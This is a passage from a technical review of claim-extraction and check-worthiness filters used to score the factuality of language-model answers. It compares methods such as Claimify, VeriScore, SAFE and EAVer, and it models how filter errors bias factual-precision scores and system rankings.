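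Claimify runs this stage three times and keeps the sentence if at least two runs find something verifiable. The runs can differ because Metropolitansky and Larson allow a little randomness in the model's output. A clear case will nearly always get the same result, but a borderline sentence could pass one time and fail another.

The Curie advice is a borderline sentence. Claimify dropped a similar piece of travel advice, about using public transport instead of renting a car, and the model's explanation was that a recommendation states no verifiable fact. But that advice didn't mention a particular place. Under the Selection prompt, the model should also consider propositions that are implicit in a sentence. One example in the prompt recommends that new companies use industry events, as Jane did at the Tech Networking Club, and keeps only the fact that Jane did so. By analogy, Claimify could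 rewrite the Curie sentence as "There is a Marie Curie museum in Warsaw" instead of dropping it. The whole answer's factual precision would be either 0.75 or the 0.67 calculated earlier, depending on that choice.

The second stage, Disambiguation, decides which ambiguous sentences to drop. The model reads the five preceding sentences and judges whether a group of readers, given the same text and the question, would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit, for example by changing "her museum" to "Marie Curie's museum". This stage also runs three times and needs two successes.

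Claimify keeps sentences with vague wording but drops those with unclear grammatical connections. For example, it keeps a statement that executives were "involved in the early days" of a company, even though the phrase doesn't specify when those days ended. In a list of energy technologies, the item on small modular reactors said that nuclear power is a carbon-free source of electricity that works in any weather. Claimify dropped this statement because it might describe either these reactors or nuclear power in general, although a checker could have looked up both.

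A checker who guesses the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence may mark a true statement as false, which is a reason to leave such sentences out. This policy seems to affect few sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded 9% of their sentences from one analysis, 8% because they were malformed (broken fragments and bare references, for example) and the rest because they failed Disambiguation.

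The last stage, Decomposition, splits what remains into claims that make sense alone. The model puts any information it has inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which parts are less certain. The prompt also requires each claim to keep the speaker. For example, "John highlights the importance of communication" can't be shortened to "Communication is important", because the answer attributes that view to John.

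Keeping the speaker in a claim can make an opinion checkable, because records may show what John said even if no evidence could show that he was right. It can also produce many claims from one sentence. In one of the prompt's examples, a sentence describes two people discussing how mentorship and networking help careers, for example by leading to promotions and raises. The sample answer combines each person with each activity and each benefit to produce twelve propositions. If all twelve enter the score, the sentence affects factual precision as much as twelve sentences with one claim each.

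### Classifying whole sentences

Some systems only decide which sentences contain a claim and leave the splitting to another component. AFaCTA, which Ni and colleagues built to help people label data, asks a language model whether a sentence contains a claim in several differently worded prompts and takes the majority answer, which reduces the influence of any one wording. Amatya and colleagues object that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, in which case more votes make the mistake look more reliable.

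Factcheck-GPT sorts sentences into four classes: factual claims, opinions, non-claims (such as questions and commands) and other. Only factual claims go on to the next step. Factcheck-GPT would probably classify "You should visit her museum in Warsaw" as a non-claim or an opinion, and so exclude it. AFaCTA's result is harder to predict. Its positive label is "contains objective information", and a model might apply that label because the sentence implies that the museum is in Warsaw.

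A sentence-level classifier keeps or discards each sentence whole, even when only part of it can be checked. If it keeps "Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was the greatest scientist of her time," a later step has to remove the opinion. If it discards the sentence, the pipeline never checks the claim about the prizes.

Small classifiers are a cheaper way to screen large amounts of text. The startup that Amatya and colleagues describe uses XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a relatively small language model that it fine-tuned to recognise check-worthy claims. The researchers also tested small general-purpose models without this fine-tuning. Given a prompt that lists six levels of check-worthiness with one example of each, these models score each statement between 0 and 1, and statements above 0.5 pass.

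The levels run from quantitative claims about society as a whole, at the top, through isolated incidents and hearsay to personal stories and logistics. That order suits a newsroom but would suit the Curie answer poorly. Advice about a museum would score very low, and Curie's birthplace probably would too. If this filter selected the claims for a factuality score, it might select none from this answer.

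Small models tend to make systematic mistakes. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, passed about 66% of the sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates, when human annotators had labelled only 26% as check-worthy. Amatya and colleagues correct for this with sentences that people have already labelled (1 for check-worthy, 0 for not). For each new statement, their method finds the k labelled sentences closest to it in meaning and measures how far the model's scores for them were from the labels. It then adds the average difference to the new score:

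corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k nearest sentences

For example, Gemma gave a score of 0.10 to "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan", which the annotators considered check-worthy. With k set to 3, the correction raised the score to 0.80 because Gemma had scored the three nearest sentences 0.70 too low on average. This moved the statement into the group to be checked. The correction can also exclude statements that had correctly passed. It lowered the score of "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices" from 0.70 to −0.03.

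This method is attractive because editors can change what the filter lets through by changing the labelled examples, without retraining the model. Anyone who wants to reproduce its decisions therefore needs the labelled examples as well as the model and the prompt.

### Filters inside a trained verifier

The pipelines above extract claims first and verify them later. VeriFastScore, from 2025, uses one fine-tuned model for both tasks. According to *EAVer*, the system searches for evidence on all the sentences of an answer in a batch, and the model then uses that evidence to extract and label the claims together. This saves many separate calls, but it also means the model already has the evidence when it chooses which claims to extract. A model trained this way could learn to favour claims that the search results cover, which would make the list of claims depend partly on the search engine.

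EAVer, the 2026 system, lists the claims before it searches. It groups those about the same person, thing or event and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the model gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short summary of the results and uses it for all the claims in the group. The three factual sentences about Curie would probably form one group, so a single doubtful date would trigger a search for all of them.

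This description contains no written rule about opinions or advice. The developers trained EAVer on 1,447 worked examples in which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copied reference lists of claims word for word and demonstrated how to check them. What EAVer treats as a claim therefore depends on who or what made the reference lists. If those lists leave out advice, EAVer will probably learn to leave it out too, and will extract no claim from the Curie advice. A reader can find an exclusion written in a prompt, but would have to study the training data to find one learned from examples.

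EAVer's confidence marks determine which claims the model looks up evidence for and which it judges from memory, but all the listed claims count towards the score. Judging from memory is efficient for a fact like Curie's birthplace but riskier for a common misconception, since a model can be confident and wrong. The version based on the model Qwen3-8B accepted about 42% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 36% in another, far less than the roughly 89% that the same model accepted before training. These figures combine mistakes made from memory with mistakes made using evidence.

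### Context, cost and the direction of error

Metropolitansky and Larson ran six of these designs on the same 396 Copilot answers, using GPT-4o for all six. They added the user's question to every prompt that lacked it, so the table lists only the other context. A sentence "passed" if the method extracted at least one claim from it or classified it as containing one.

| Design | Context besides the question | Sentences passed | Claims per answer |
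|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | The paragraph | 96.5% | 73 |
| SAFE | None for splitting, the whole answer for revision | 98.7% | 61 |
| VeriScore | Three sentences before, one after | 40.4% | 19 |
| Claimify | Five sentences before, and five after for Selection only | 58.3% | 32 |
| AFaCTA | One sentence on either side | 70.9% | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | None | 71.5% | – |

The human annotators' figure was about 63%. SAFE's row probably doesn't include its relevance check, because Metropolitansky and Larson mention only splitting and revision when they describe the method.

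VeriScore and Claimify are both designed to select verifiable content, but VeriScore passed far fewer sentences, perhaps partly because it focuses on named entities and numbers. In Claimify's examples, even general statements count as verifiable if they report something that happened, such as a statement that people discuss AI in the context of its limitations in ethics and privacy. When a sentence is mostly opinion, Claimify finds the factual part in a separate step, whereas VeriScore's model has to find it while also splitting the sentence and replacing its pronouns.

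Context matters most for short sentences. In an example from Claimify's prompt, the one-word answer "John" is a verifiable claim when it follows the question "Who is the CEO of Company X?", but a classifier given only the word can't identify it as one. Factcheck-GPT's original prompt includes neither the question nor the neighbouring sentences, so the model is likely to miss such claims. However, the model has to process any added context again for every sentence, and it may extract material that belongs to a neighbouring sentence, as VeriScore's small model sometimes did.

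The number of calls to a language model varies even more than the amount of context. The Copilot answers averaged about 16 sentences, so VeriScore, which makes one call per sentence, would need about 16 calls for a typical answer. Claimify makes three calls for a sentence that it drops at the first stage and seven for one that goes through every stage, or roughly 90 per answer. SAFE runs its revision and relevance prompts once each per claim, so 61 claims add 122 calls to the 16 for splitting. In 2024 Song and colleagues found that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. VeriScore's small extractor took about four hours to process 400 GPT-4o answers on one graphics card.

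Extracting more claims also leads to more searches. In *EAVer*'s tests, SAFE made an average of 107 searches per answer, VeriScore 19, VeriFastScore 16 and EAVer about 3. SAFE makes so many because it extracts many claims and can refine its query several times for each one. EAVer saves searches by skipping claims it is confident about and by sharing evidence between claims. Separate searches for Curie's birthplace, her prizes and her move to Paris would probably return many of the same pages.

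Any filter will make some mistakes, and its designers can influence which kind. VeriScore's exclusions make it more likely to miss a claim than to let an opinion through, and Claimify drops ambiguous sentences to avoid misreading them. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *To Call or Not to Call*, which studies when a model should use tools such as web search and measures the factuality of the model's answers to see whether the tools helped. They prompt GPT-4o to extract every distinct assertion "that could be true or false", without adding new claims, and to "prefer recall over precision", which in the terms used here means filter recall over filter precision.

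Wu and colleagues cite VeriScore as the template for their method, but their prompt contains none of its exclusions for opinions, advice or hypotheticals. A pipeline that "follows VeriScore" may therefore have a very different filter. The instructions conflict on the museum sentence. It only implies that the museum exists, so extracting that might count as adding a claim, but a model that errs toward recall might include it anyway. The model is more likely to extract "Her life is an inspiration to us all", because it is at least phrased as an assertion.

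Preferring recall makes sense if a later step can discard unsuitable claims, since claims the extractor misses can't be recovered. The pipeline in *Confirmation bias* has such a filter, but Wu and colleagues send the extracted claims straight to the verifier, which must mark a claim as incorrect unless it is clearly correct. The verifier has no option for "not a factual claim", so the remark about Curie's inspiring life would probably count as an error.

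## How accurate are the filters?

A filter can keep a statement that nobody can verify, or drop one that a verifier could have checked. Metropolitansky and Larson counted both kinds of mistake for the six methods in the table above. They compared each method's decisions with human labels for 5,900 sentences from BingCheck, the dataset of Copilot answers. About 63% of these sentences contained a factual claim.

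Besides filter precision and filter recall, they reported specificity, the share of unverifiable sentences that a method correctly leaves out.

### Results per 1,000 sentences

In 1,000 sentences with the same mix, 630 would contain something verifiable and 370 would not. The last two columns apply each method's published rates to those numbers.

| Method | Filter precision | Filter recall | Specificity | Verifiable sentences passed (of 630) | Unverifiable sentences passed (of 370) |
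|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 592 | 43 |
| VeriScore | 98.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 427 | 8 |
| AFaCTA | 79.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 595 | 149 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 79.0% | 96.1% | 56.5% | 605 | 161 |
| SAFE | 64.3% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 627 | 346 |
| DnD | 63.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 627 | 360 |

SAFE and DnD filter out almost nothing. A program that kept every sentence would have a filter precision of 63% and perfect filter recall, and both methods score very close to that. SAFE's relevance check, which probably wasn't part of this test, is not designed to remove opinions.

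VeriScore, by contrast, lets in only 8 unverifiable sentences but misses 203 verifiable ones, almost a third of the total. Of the 565 sentences it discards, 36% are verifiable. Claimify makes fewer and more evenly divided errors, missing 38 verifiable sentences and letting in 43 unverifiable ones. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT find about as many verifiable sentences as Claimify but let in three to four times as many unverifiable ones.

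A filter's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, can hide these differences. F1 is 93.5% for Claimify, 80.2% for VeriScore, 78.2% for SAFE and 77.5% for DnD. A filter that passed every sentence would score 77.3%. By this measure VeriScore looks only slightly better than no filter, although it removes nearly all of the unverifiable sentences.

Filter precision also depends on how much of the text is verifiable. If answers were mostly advice, only 200 of every 1,000 sentences might be verifiable. If each method's recall and specificity stayed the same, Claimify would then pass 188 verifiable sentences and 94 unverifiable ones, and its filter precision would fall from 93% to 67%. VeriScore's would fall only to 89%. A filter that works well on encyclopedic answers could therefore let a lot of opinion into the score on other prompts.

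Factuality scores count claims rather than sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson's sample sizes can be used to estimate the share of claims that came from sentences annotators had labelled unverifiable. Among well-formed claims that follow from the answer, this share is about 3% for VeriScore, 8% for Claimify, 32% for SAFE and 34% for DnD. Some of those claims may still be checkable, since an extractor can find a fact that the annotators overlooked.

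### Parts of sentences

A method can pass the right sentence and still extract the wrong claims from it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One method might extract "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another might extract one claim about the 50 stars and one about the 13 stripes. Both get full credit in a sentence-level evaluation, but only the second gives a verifier the numbers.

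Element-level coverage measures how well a filter separates verifiable from unverifiable information. GPT-4o first divides a sentence into elements, or separate pieces of information, and labels each one verifiable or unverifiable. In response to a second prompt, it judges whether the extracted claims cover each element explicitly, only by implication, or not at all. Filter recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims cover, whether explicitly or by implication. Specificity is the share of unverifiable elements that the claims don't state explicitly. An opinion that is only implied doesn't count against the filter, because its inclusion may be accidental.

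In the flag sentence, the numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable elements and "iconic" is an unverifiable one. The first method covers neither number but includes the opinion, so it gets all three wrong, while the second gets all three right.

| Method | Filter recall, sentences | Filter recall, elements | Specificity, elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
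| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore's recall falls to 56.1% because it drops some sentences entirely and leaves out some verifiable elements of the sentences it keeps. If kept and dropped sentences have about the same number of verifiable elements, VeriScore covers roughly 83% of those in the sentences it keeps (56.1 divided by 67.8). The same calculation gives about 93% for Claimify and DnD and 88% for SAFE. Most of VeriScore's loss therefore comes from dropping whole sentences. The rest may come partly from its focus on names and numbers.

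SAFE passes nearly every sentence, but its claims still leave out about one verifiable element in eight, so information is also lost in ways other than filtering.

These figures probably overstate the performance of all four methods a little. Metropolitansky and Larson kept only the 81% of sentences for which GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on whether there was anything verifiable, and the excluded sentences are likely to include many borderline cases. They also reviewed 806 coverage labels by hand and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had marked an element as covered when it was not. For example, it combined "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" with "Dopamine is a brain chemical" and concluded that the claims covered the release of dopamine, but music might stimulate the release of only other brain chemicals.

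### Claims that misstate the answer

Extraction can also change what an answer says. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to test whether each claim followed from its sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question. About 99% of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims did, compared with 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of DnD's. DnD produced so many claims that the 11% that failed came to about 3,000.

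Some of these statements are true. One answer mentioned the Curiosity rover without naming its owner, and the extractor changed this to "NASA's Curiosity rover". A verifier would confirm that detail, and the model would get credit for something the extractor added. In another claim, the extractor described critics of the Eiffel Tower as present at the 1889 World's Fair, a detail that was not in the answer.

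Leaving out context can be just as misleading. Suppose an answer says that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in context. To see how often missing context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o add as much context as possible to each claim, then searched for evidence on both versions. With Google as the search engine, the two versions received different verdicts for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the method. Ordinary variation in search results may explain some of these disagreements. The rates were similar across methods, so a careful filter doesn't seem to protect against this problem.

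### Limits of the comparison

Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test on which it scored highest. Claimify's prompt and the annotators' guidelines use the same definition of a factual claim and even share a worked example about Jane at the Tech Networking Club. The test measured the other methods against a standard that their designers hadn't chosen. VeriScore uses a narrower definition, so some of the 203 sentences it misses may be intentional exclusions.

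Claimify agreed with the final labels on 91.8% of sentences, compared with the roughly 87% estimated earlier for the human annotators. One of Claimify's designers settled the disputed labels, so part of that lead may reflect that person's view of the borderline cases.

Claimify also benefits slightly because the few sentences it dropped as ambiguous don't count as misses. Even if every one contained a factual claim, counting them would lower its filter recall by only about two points.

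The test covers one dataset, BingCheck, and one model, GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. Song and colleagues developed VeriScore's prompt with GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a different model may apply the prompt's exclusions less strictly. Copilot wrote BingCheck's answers from web search results, so they probably contain more checkable material than a typical chatbot conversation. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing political speeches and social media posts, and trying other models.

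These problems make small differences unreliable, such as the one between AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT. They are less likely to explain SAFE's specificity of 6.5%, since its extraction prompt has no instruction to leave out unverifiable sentences. VeriScore's low recall is probably real too, but its 26-point gap with Claimify could be smaller under a neutral definition.

### What raters preferred

Song and colleagues' 2024 comparison of claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE is much more favourable to VeriScore. Three raters compared the lists for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements, 19 of them close. All three agreed on 99 of the texts. The 120 texts came equally from eight sources, including Wikipedia articles, short stories and answers to history questions.

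How well this result measures filter recall depends on what the raters thought they were judging, and Song and colleagues describe the task in three ways. In one, the raters choose the list with the least unverifiable content. In another, the chosen list should also have the most verifiable content. The question on the raters' screen was which list "better covers the verifiable content".

Under the first description, low recall can't hurt a method. An empty list contains no unverifiable content, so no other list can beat it. The other two descriptions give raters a reason to mark down omissions, but a choice between two lists still doesn't separate omissions from claims that should have been left out. SAFE's list would often include claims that VeriScore had missed, but also items like "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about Longwood House, starting with "Longwood House is a place".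 A rater could notice VeriScore's omissions and still reasonably prefer its list.

Both results can be right, as the counts from BingCheck show. In 1,000 sentences, SAFE would make about 349 mistakes and VeriScore about 211. A rater who cared equally about both kinds of mistake would usually choose VeriScore, even though it misses a third of the verifiable sentences.

The definition of "verifiable" also matters in this study. In Song and colleagues' example, a student tells a story about a geometry test. One list contains claims such as "I am currently in 9th grade", and the other contains only "No verifiable claims". The second list follows VeriScore's exclusion of personal experiences, but a rater with a broader definition might choose the first.

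### Does the same filter give the same result twice?

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, reports that two VeriScore runs on the same responses gave identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. The other lists may have differed by only a claim or two. Most of the models in the study wrote responses with about 25 to 30 claims, and if each claim had a 97% chance of reappearing word for word, independently of the others, a list of 27 would come out identical only 44% of the time. Larger changes are also possible, because a count of identical lists doesn't measure how much the others differed.

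A repeated evaluation in the same paper suggests that the effect on an average score can be modest. When the researchers evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, its F1@100 changed by 1.5 points. That difference includes any variation in searching and verifying, and with so few prompts it could easily be due to chance. But even this much variation matters when comparing two models that are only a point or two apart.

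Changing the extracting model has a larger effect than repeating a run. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a small Mistral model they had trained to imitate it, and the two gave identical output for only 131 of 300 sentences. Many of the other outputs differed mainly in wording. Two of the researchers judged the 169 pairs that didn't match, and for 106 of them they agreed on which output was better or that it was hard to choose. GPT-4 did slightly better overall. An evaluator who switches to the smaller model may therefore get claims of similar quality, though the claims themselves will often differ.

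### Claims that aren't claims

Despite its high filter precision on BingCheck, VeriScore sometimes extracts text that isn't a claim. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers independently examined 300 VeriScore extractions from biographies and answers to general instructions. Both judged 24 of them, or 8%, not to be claims.

Some of these errors seem to come from lists. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, the model introduced and then listed her singles. VeriScore extracted bare titles such as "One Moment More" as separate claims, and the verifier marked them as supported. A title doesn't assert anything, so it is unclear what the verifier confirmed. Attaching the introduction to each title would have produced the claim that Smith released a single with that name.

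The 8% comes from a sample in which the researchers deliberately included similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so it doesn't estimate how often VeriScore makes this mistake in normal use. The usual rate may be lower, because irrelevant claims are less common in ordinary output than in the sample, and fragments are probably more common among irrelevant claims.

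Metropolitansky and Larson found far fewer such errors. They used a language model to look for malformed claims, such as incomplete statements and bare references, and identified only about two among VeriScore's 7,475. The two groups looked for somewhat different errors in very different text. The biographies came from versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a small model that often lacked information about its subjects. A filter's error rate on the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson used may be a poor guide to its error rate on that kind of writing.

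### Check-worthiness classifiers

The best recent models still have trouble reproducing human judgements of what is worth checking. Amatya and colleagues tested several on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates and on 317 English texts from CheckThat! 2024. The table gives each model's F1 for the check-worthy class, before correction using similar labelled sentences.

| Model | 2016 debates | CheckThat! 2024 |
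|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.631 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.517 | 0.655 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 0.505 | 0.547 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.425 | 0.513 |

Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, passed practically everything, so the bottom row is a useful baseline. The next two models score only moderately better on the debates, and they make opposite errors. Gemma 3 4B found 90% of the check-worthy sentences, but only 36% of the sentences it passed were check-worthy. The fine-tuned model's published scores for the two classes imply that it found only about a third of the check-worthy sentences and passed almost nothing else. It had trained on earlier sentences from both sources, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain why it missed so many.

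With the correction, which used the ten most similar labelled sentences, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.72 on the debates and the fine-tuned model about 0.63. The labelled sentences came from the 2012 debates, and their labels came from the same project. Some of the improvement therefore probably reflects what ClaimBuster's annotators considered important, and it might not carry over to another newsroom or to chatbot answers.

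Hyben and colleagues report much higher figures for their multilingual dataset, MultiCW. Half of its texts are check-worthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model they trained on it, mDeBERTa, was right 92% of the time, with 97% on formal text and 88% on informal text such as social media posts. The best general-purpose model, which was not trained on MultiCW, reached 79%. The general-purpose models they tested were not the newest even when the paper appeared in February 2026, and their results depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 59% with a simple prompt and 75% when told to reason step by step, while GPT-4.1 did better with the simple prompt.

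The way Hyben and colleagues built MultiCW may have made the task easier for trained models. The formal texts labelled check-worthy come from fact-checking sources, and those labelled not check-worthy come from Wikipedia. A model could classify most of these texts correctly by learning to recognise the style of an encyclopedia. General-purpose models had no chance to learn this shortcut, which could explain part of their lower accuracy.

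With informal text, the trained models may similarly have learned to recognise translations. For 11 of the 16 languages, the source data contained no informal texts labelled not check-worthy, so the researchers used machine translations from English. Trained models did best in Portuguese, French and German, which are among those 11 languages, and worst in Arabic, where both labels had original texts. Hyben and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how languages express claims.

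### Do the results transfer?

Hyben and colleagues also tested their trained models on four new languages, including Italian and Dutch. mDeBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and a second model, XLM-R, fell from 92% to 81%. On informal text in the new languages, XLM-R's accuracy was 73%. The mix of topics was similar to that in the training data, mostly health and politics, so this mainly tests transfer between languages. It gives little evidence about how a filter trained on political posts would handle a chatbot's explanation of a tax form.

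*EAVer* reports a more direct test on model answers, comparing extracted claims with reference lists from two datasets. The VeriFastScore dataset, which shares its name with the system, supplied EAVer's training data. FaStFact-Bench has human annotations and was not used in training. Extraction F1 is the harmonic mean of the extraction precision and recall described earlier.

| System | VeriFastScore data | FaStFact-Bench |
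|---|---|---|
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 65.6% | 71.8% |
| VeriFastScore | 81.3% | 46.1% |
| VeriScore | 77.5% | 46.6% |
| SAFE | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.4% | 65.3% |

EAVer has the highest score in both columns, but its training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points on the familiar data and by only about 2 points on FaStFact-Bench. Much of what the model learned may have been how claims are worded in one dataset.

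VeriScore scores 31 points lower on FaStFact-Bench than on the other dataset. Different conventions for splitting text into claims seem a more likely cause than greater difficulty, since the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 6 points higher on FaStFact-Bench. Because the scoring matches claims one-to-one, a single long claim from VeriScore would leave at least two of three short reference claims unmatched, even if it included all their verifiable content.

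Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 6.5 points below the untrained Qwen3-8B on FaStFact-Bench. A much more capable model is unlikely to be worse at recognising factual claims, so the small model probably scores higher only because it divides answers more like the reference lists do.

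## How do filter errors bias a score?

A filter can miss a third of the verifiable claims in an answer without changing the answer's factual precision, as long as the missed claims are as accurate as the ones it keeps. If the missed claims are less accurate, the score goes up. Filter recall therefore doesn't show the size or direction of the error in a score.

### A formula for the measured score

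Six quantities determine the result:

- p, the share of statements that are verifiable
- g, the share of those that the evidence supports, which is the factual precision a perfect filter would give
- a, the filter's recall on supported claims
- b, the filter's recall on unsupported claims
- f, the share of unverifiable statements that the filter lets through (1 minus its specificity)
- u, the share of these that the verifier accepts as supported

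The derivation is original rather than taken from a published paper. It assumes that the verifier judges every verifiable claim correctly. Supported claims make up p·g of all statements, and the filter passes a share a of them. It also passes a share b of the unsupported claims and a share f of the unverifiable statements. The verifier accepts all of the supported claims, none of the unsupported ones and a share u of the unverifiable statements. Dividing what it accepts by what the filter passed gives:

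measured score = [p·g·a + (1 − p)·f·u] / [p·g·a + p·(1 − g)·b + (1 − p)·f]

A perfect filter has a = b = 1 and f = 0, and the score is then g.

The formula is easier to use in two steps. Among the verifiable claims that pass, the supported share is

g′ = g·a / [g·a + (1 − g)·b]

and, with F for filter precision, the measured score is a weighted average:

measured score = F·g′ + (1 − F)·u

If the filter finds supported and unsupported claims at the same rate (a = b), then g′ = g, and missed claims cause no bias of their own, though they do give more weight to any opinions that get through. If the filter misses unsupported claims more often, it multiplies the odds of support by a/b. For example, when 80% of claims are supported, the odds are 4 to 1. A filter that finds supported claims twice as often as unsupported ones raises the odds to 8 to 1, so 89% of the claims it finds are supported.

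Unverifiable statements that pass the filter pull the score towards u, the rate at which the verifier accepts them. This usually lowers the score, because a search will rarely confirm an opinion, but it can raise the score of a weak model. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the base model's factual precision on biographies was only 0.351, and VeriScore's verifier accepted some bare song titles as supported. If the verifier accepted half of all such fragments, the ones that passed the filter would raise that model's average.

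Unverifiable statements that pass the filter also shrink the score differences between systems. If two systems write the same proportion of opinion and the filter treats both evenly, a 10-point difference in g is multiplied by the filter's precision, F. At SAFE's filter precision of 64%, the scores differ by about 6 points.

### The effect on 1,000 sentences

This example assumes that 630 of 1,000 sentences are verifiable, as in BingCheck, and that each sentence is one claim. It also assumes that the evidence supports 80% of the verifiable claims (g = 0.8) and that the verifier accepts 20% of the unverifiable ones (u = 0.2). The values of g and u are hypothetical. The filters in the table have the error rates that Metropolitansky and Larson measured, but the scores are not real results for those methods.

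| Filter | Supported claims passed (of 504) | Unsupported claims passed (of 126) | Unverifiable sentences passed (of 370) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 504 | 126 | 0 | 80% |
| SAFE-like | 501 | 125 | 346 | 59% |
| Claimify-like | 473 | 118 | 43 | 76% |
| VeriScore-like, a = b = 0.678 | 342 | 85 | 8 | 79% |
| VeriScore-like, a = 0.75, b = 0.39 | 378 | 49 | 8 | 87% |

The SAFE-like filter finds nearly every claim but gives the worst estimate, 21 points too low. The first VeriScore-like filter misses about 200 claims, but its estimate is only one point off because it misses supported and unsupported claims at the same rate. Its score also depends least on the assumed value of u. If the verifier accepted half of the unverifiable sentences instead of a fifth, the SAFE-like score would rise from 59% to 69%, while the first VeriScore-like score would still round to 79%.

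The last two rows have the same overall filter recall, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.678, and the same filter precision. A standard evaluation of filters would rate them the same, yet their factuality scores differ by eight points. The bias can also go the other way. With a = 0.63 and b = 0.87, recall is again 67.8%, but the score falls to 73%. At the same recall, the score would be about 70% if the filter passed all the unsupported claims and about 99% if it passed none.

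Errors can also cancel out. If the filter in the last row let through 60 unverifiable sentences instead of 8, the measured score would be 80%, which is correct. If an evaluator then improved the prompt to exclude opinions, the score would become less accurate.

### Are false claims easier to miss?

Metropolitansky and Larson report one recall figure per method, covering true and false claims together, so their results can't show whether a and b differ. There are reasons to expect either one to be larger.

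An extractor may use background knowledge to correct a mistake as it rewrites a sentence. Changing the date of Marie Curie's move to Paris from 1895 to 1891 would make a false claim true and raise the answer's factual precision from 67% to 100%. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong or contradicts another claim. It also asks for at most ten claims per answer. Such a limit is harmless if the extractor picks claims at random, but if the extractor starts with the best-known facts, which are probably the most accurate, the limit will lower b more than a.

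On the other hand, invented details often look easy to check. A filter that selects for names and numbers will pass a false date or a made-up book title, but it may drop a true general statement. In that case b would be higher than a.

This question is hard to settle from published data, as a small human evaluation in *VeriFastScore* (2025) shows. The first author reviewed 401 claims from 21 responses and found that the system had left out claims in about 29% of cases. The system was less reliable when a response mixed factual and non-factual content. The paper reports how many claims were missing but not whether they were true. It also reports that 76% of the system's verification errors were claims wrongly marked as supported. These errors also raise a score, and the formula above does not include them.

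### When two systems swap places

Filter errors can bias some systems' scores more than others, and so change the ranking, because systems differ in how much opinion they write and how precisely they word their claims.

Suppose System X writes mostly facts (90% of its statements are verifiable) and the evidence supports 80% of them. System Y mixes facts and advice equally, and the evidence supports 85% of its facts. With u still at 0.2 and even recall, the filters produce these scores:

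| Filter | System X (correct score 80%) | System Y (correct score 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-like | 74% | 54% |
| Claimify-like | 79% | 78% |
| VeriScore-like | 80% | 83% |

Only the VeriScore-like filter ranks Y above X. The Claimify-like filter lets through just 12% of unverifiable statements, but it still ranks X above Y because Y produces five times as many such statements as X.

Vague wording can have the same effect. Imagine one system that always gives names and dates, so the filter passes 90% of its claims whether or not they are supported, and its score of 85% is accurate. A second system is right only 75% of the time but becomes vague when it is unsure. If the filter passes 80% of its supported claims and 30% of its unsupported ones, the second system scores 89%, higher than the first. If the filter kept vague claims, the verifier would mark many of them unsupported because the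 search results don't settle them, and the second system would score lower than the first.

Verifier errors also affect rankings. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared automatic checkers with human labels on datasets that contained answers from several systems. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, misjudged 26% of the system pairs on average, and a smaller specialised checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, misjudged 20%. In these cases, the checkers either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. No checker rated a significantly worse system as significantly better. However, the checkers all judged the same list of claims for each system, so this test doesn't include errors from filtering.

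### F1@K

Missed claims can lower F1@K even when they leave factual precision unchanged, because they reduce the number of supported claims. The size of the loss depends on K. If an answer has 30 verifiable claims, 24 of them supported, and the filter misses some without changing precision, F1@K falls below 0.8 when K is fixed at 30 but stays at 0.8 when K equals the number of claims the filter passed. The second case applies to a typical answer in VeriScore, where Song and colleagues set K to the median number of extracted claims.

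| Filter | S | T | Factual precision | F1@K, K = 30 | F1@K, K = T |
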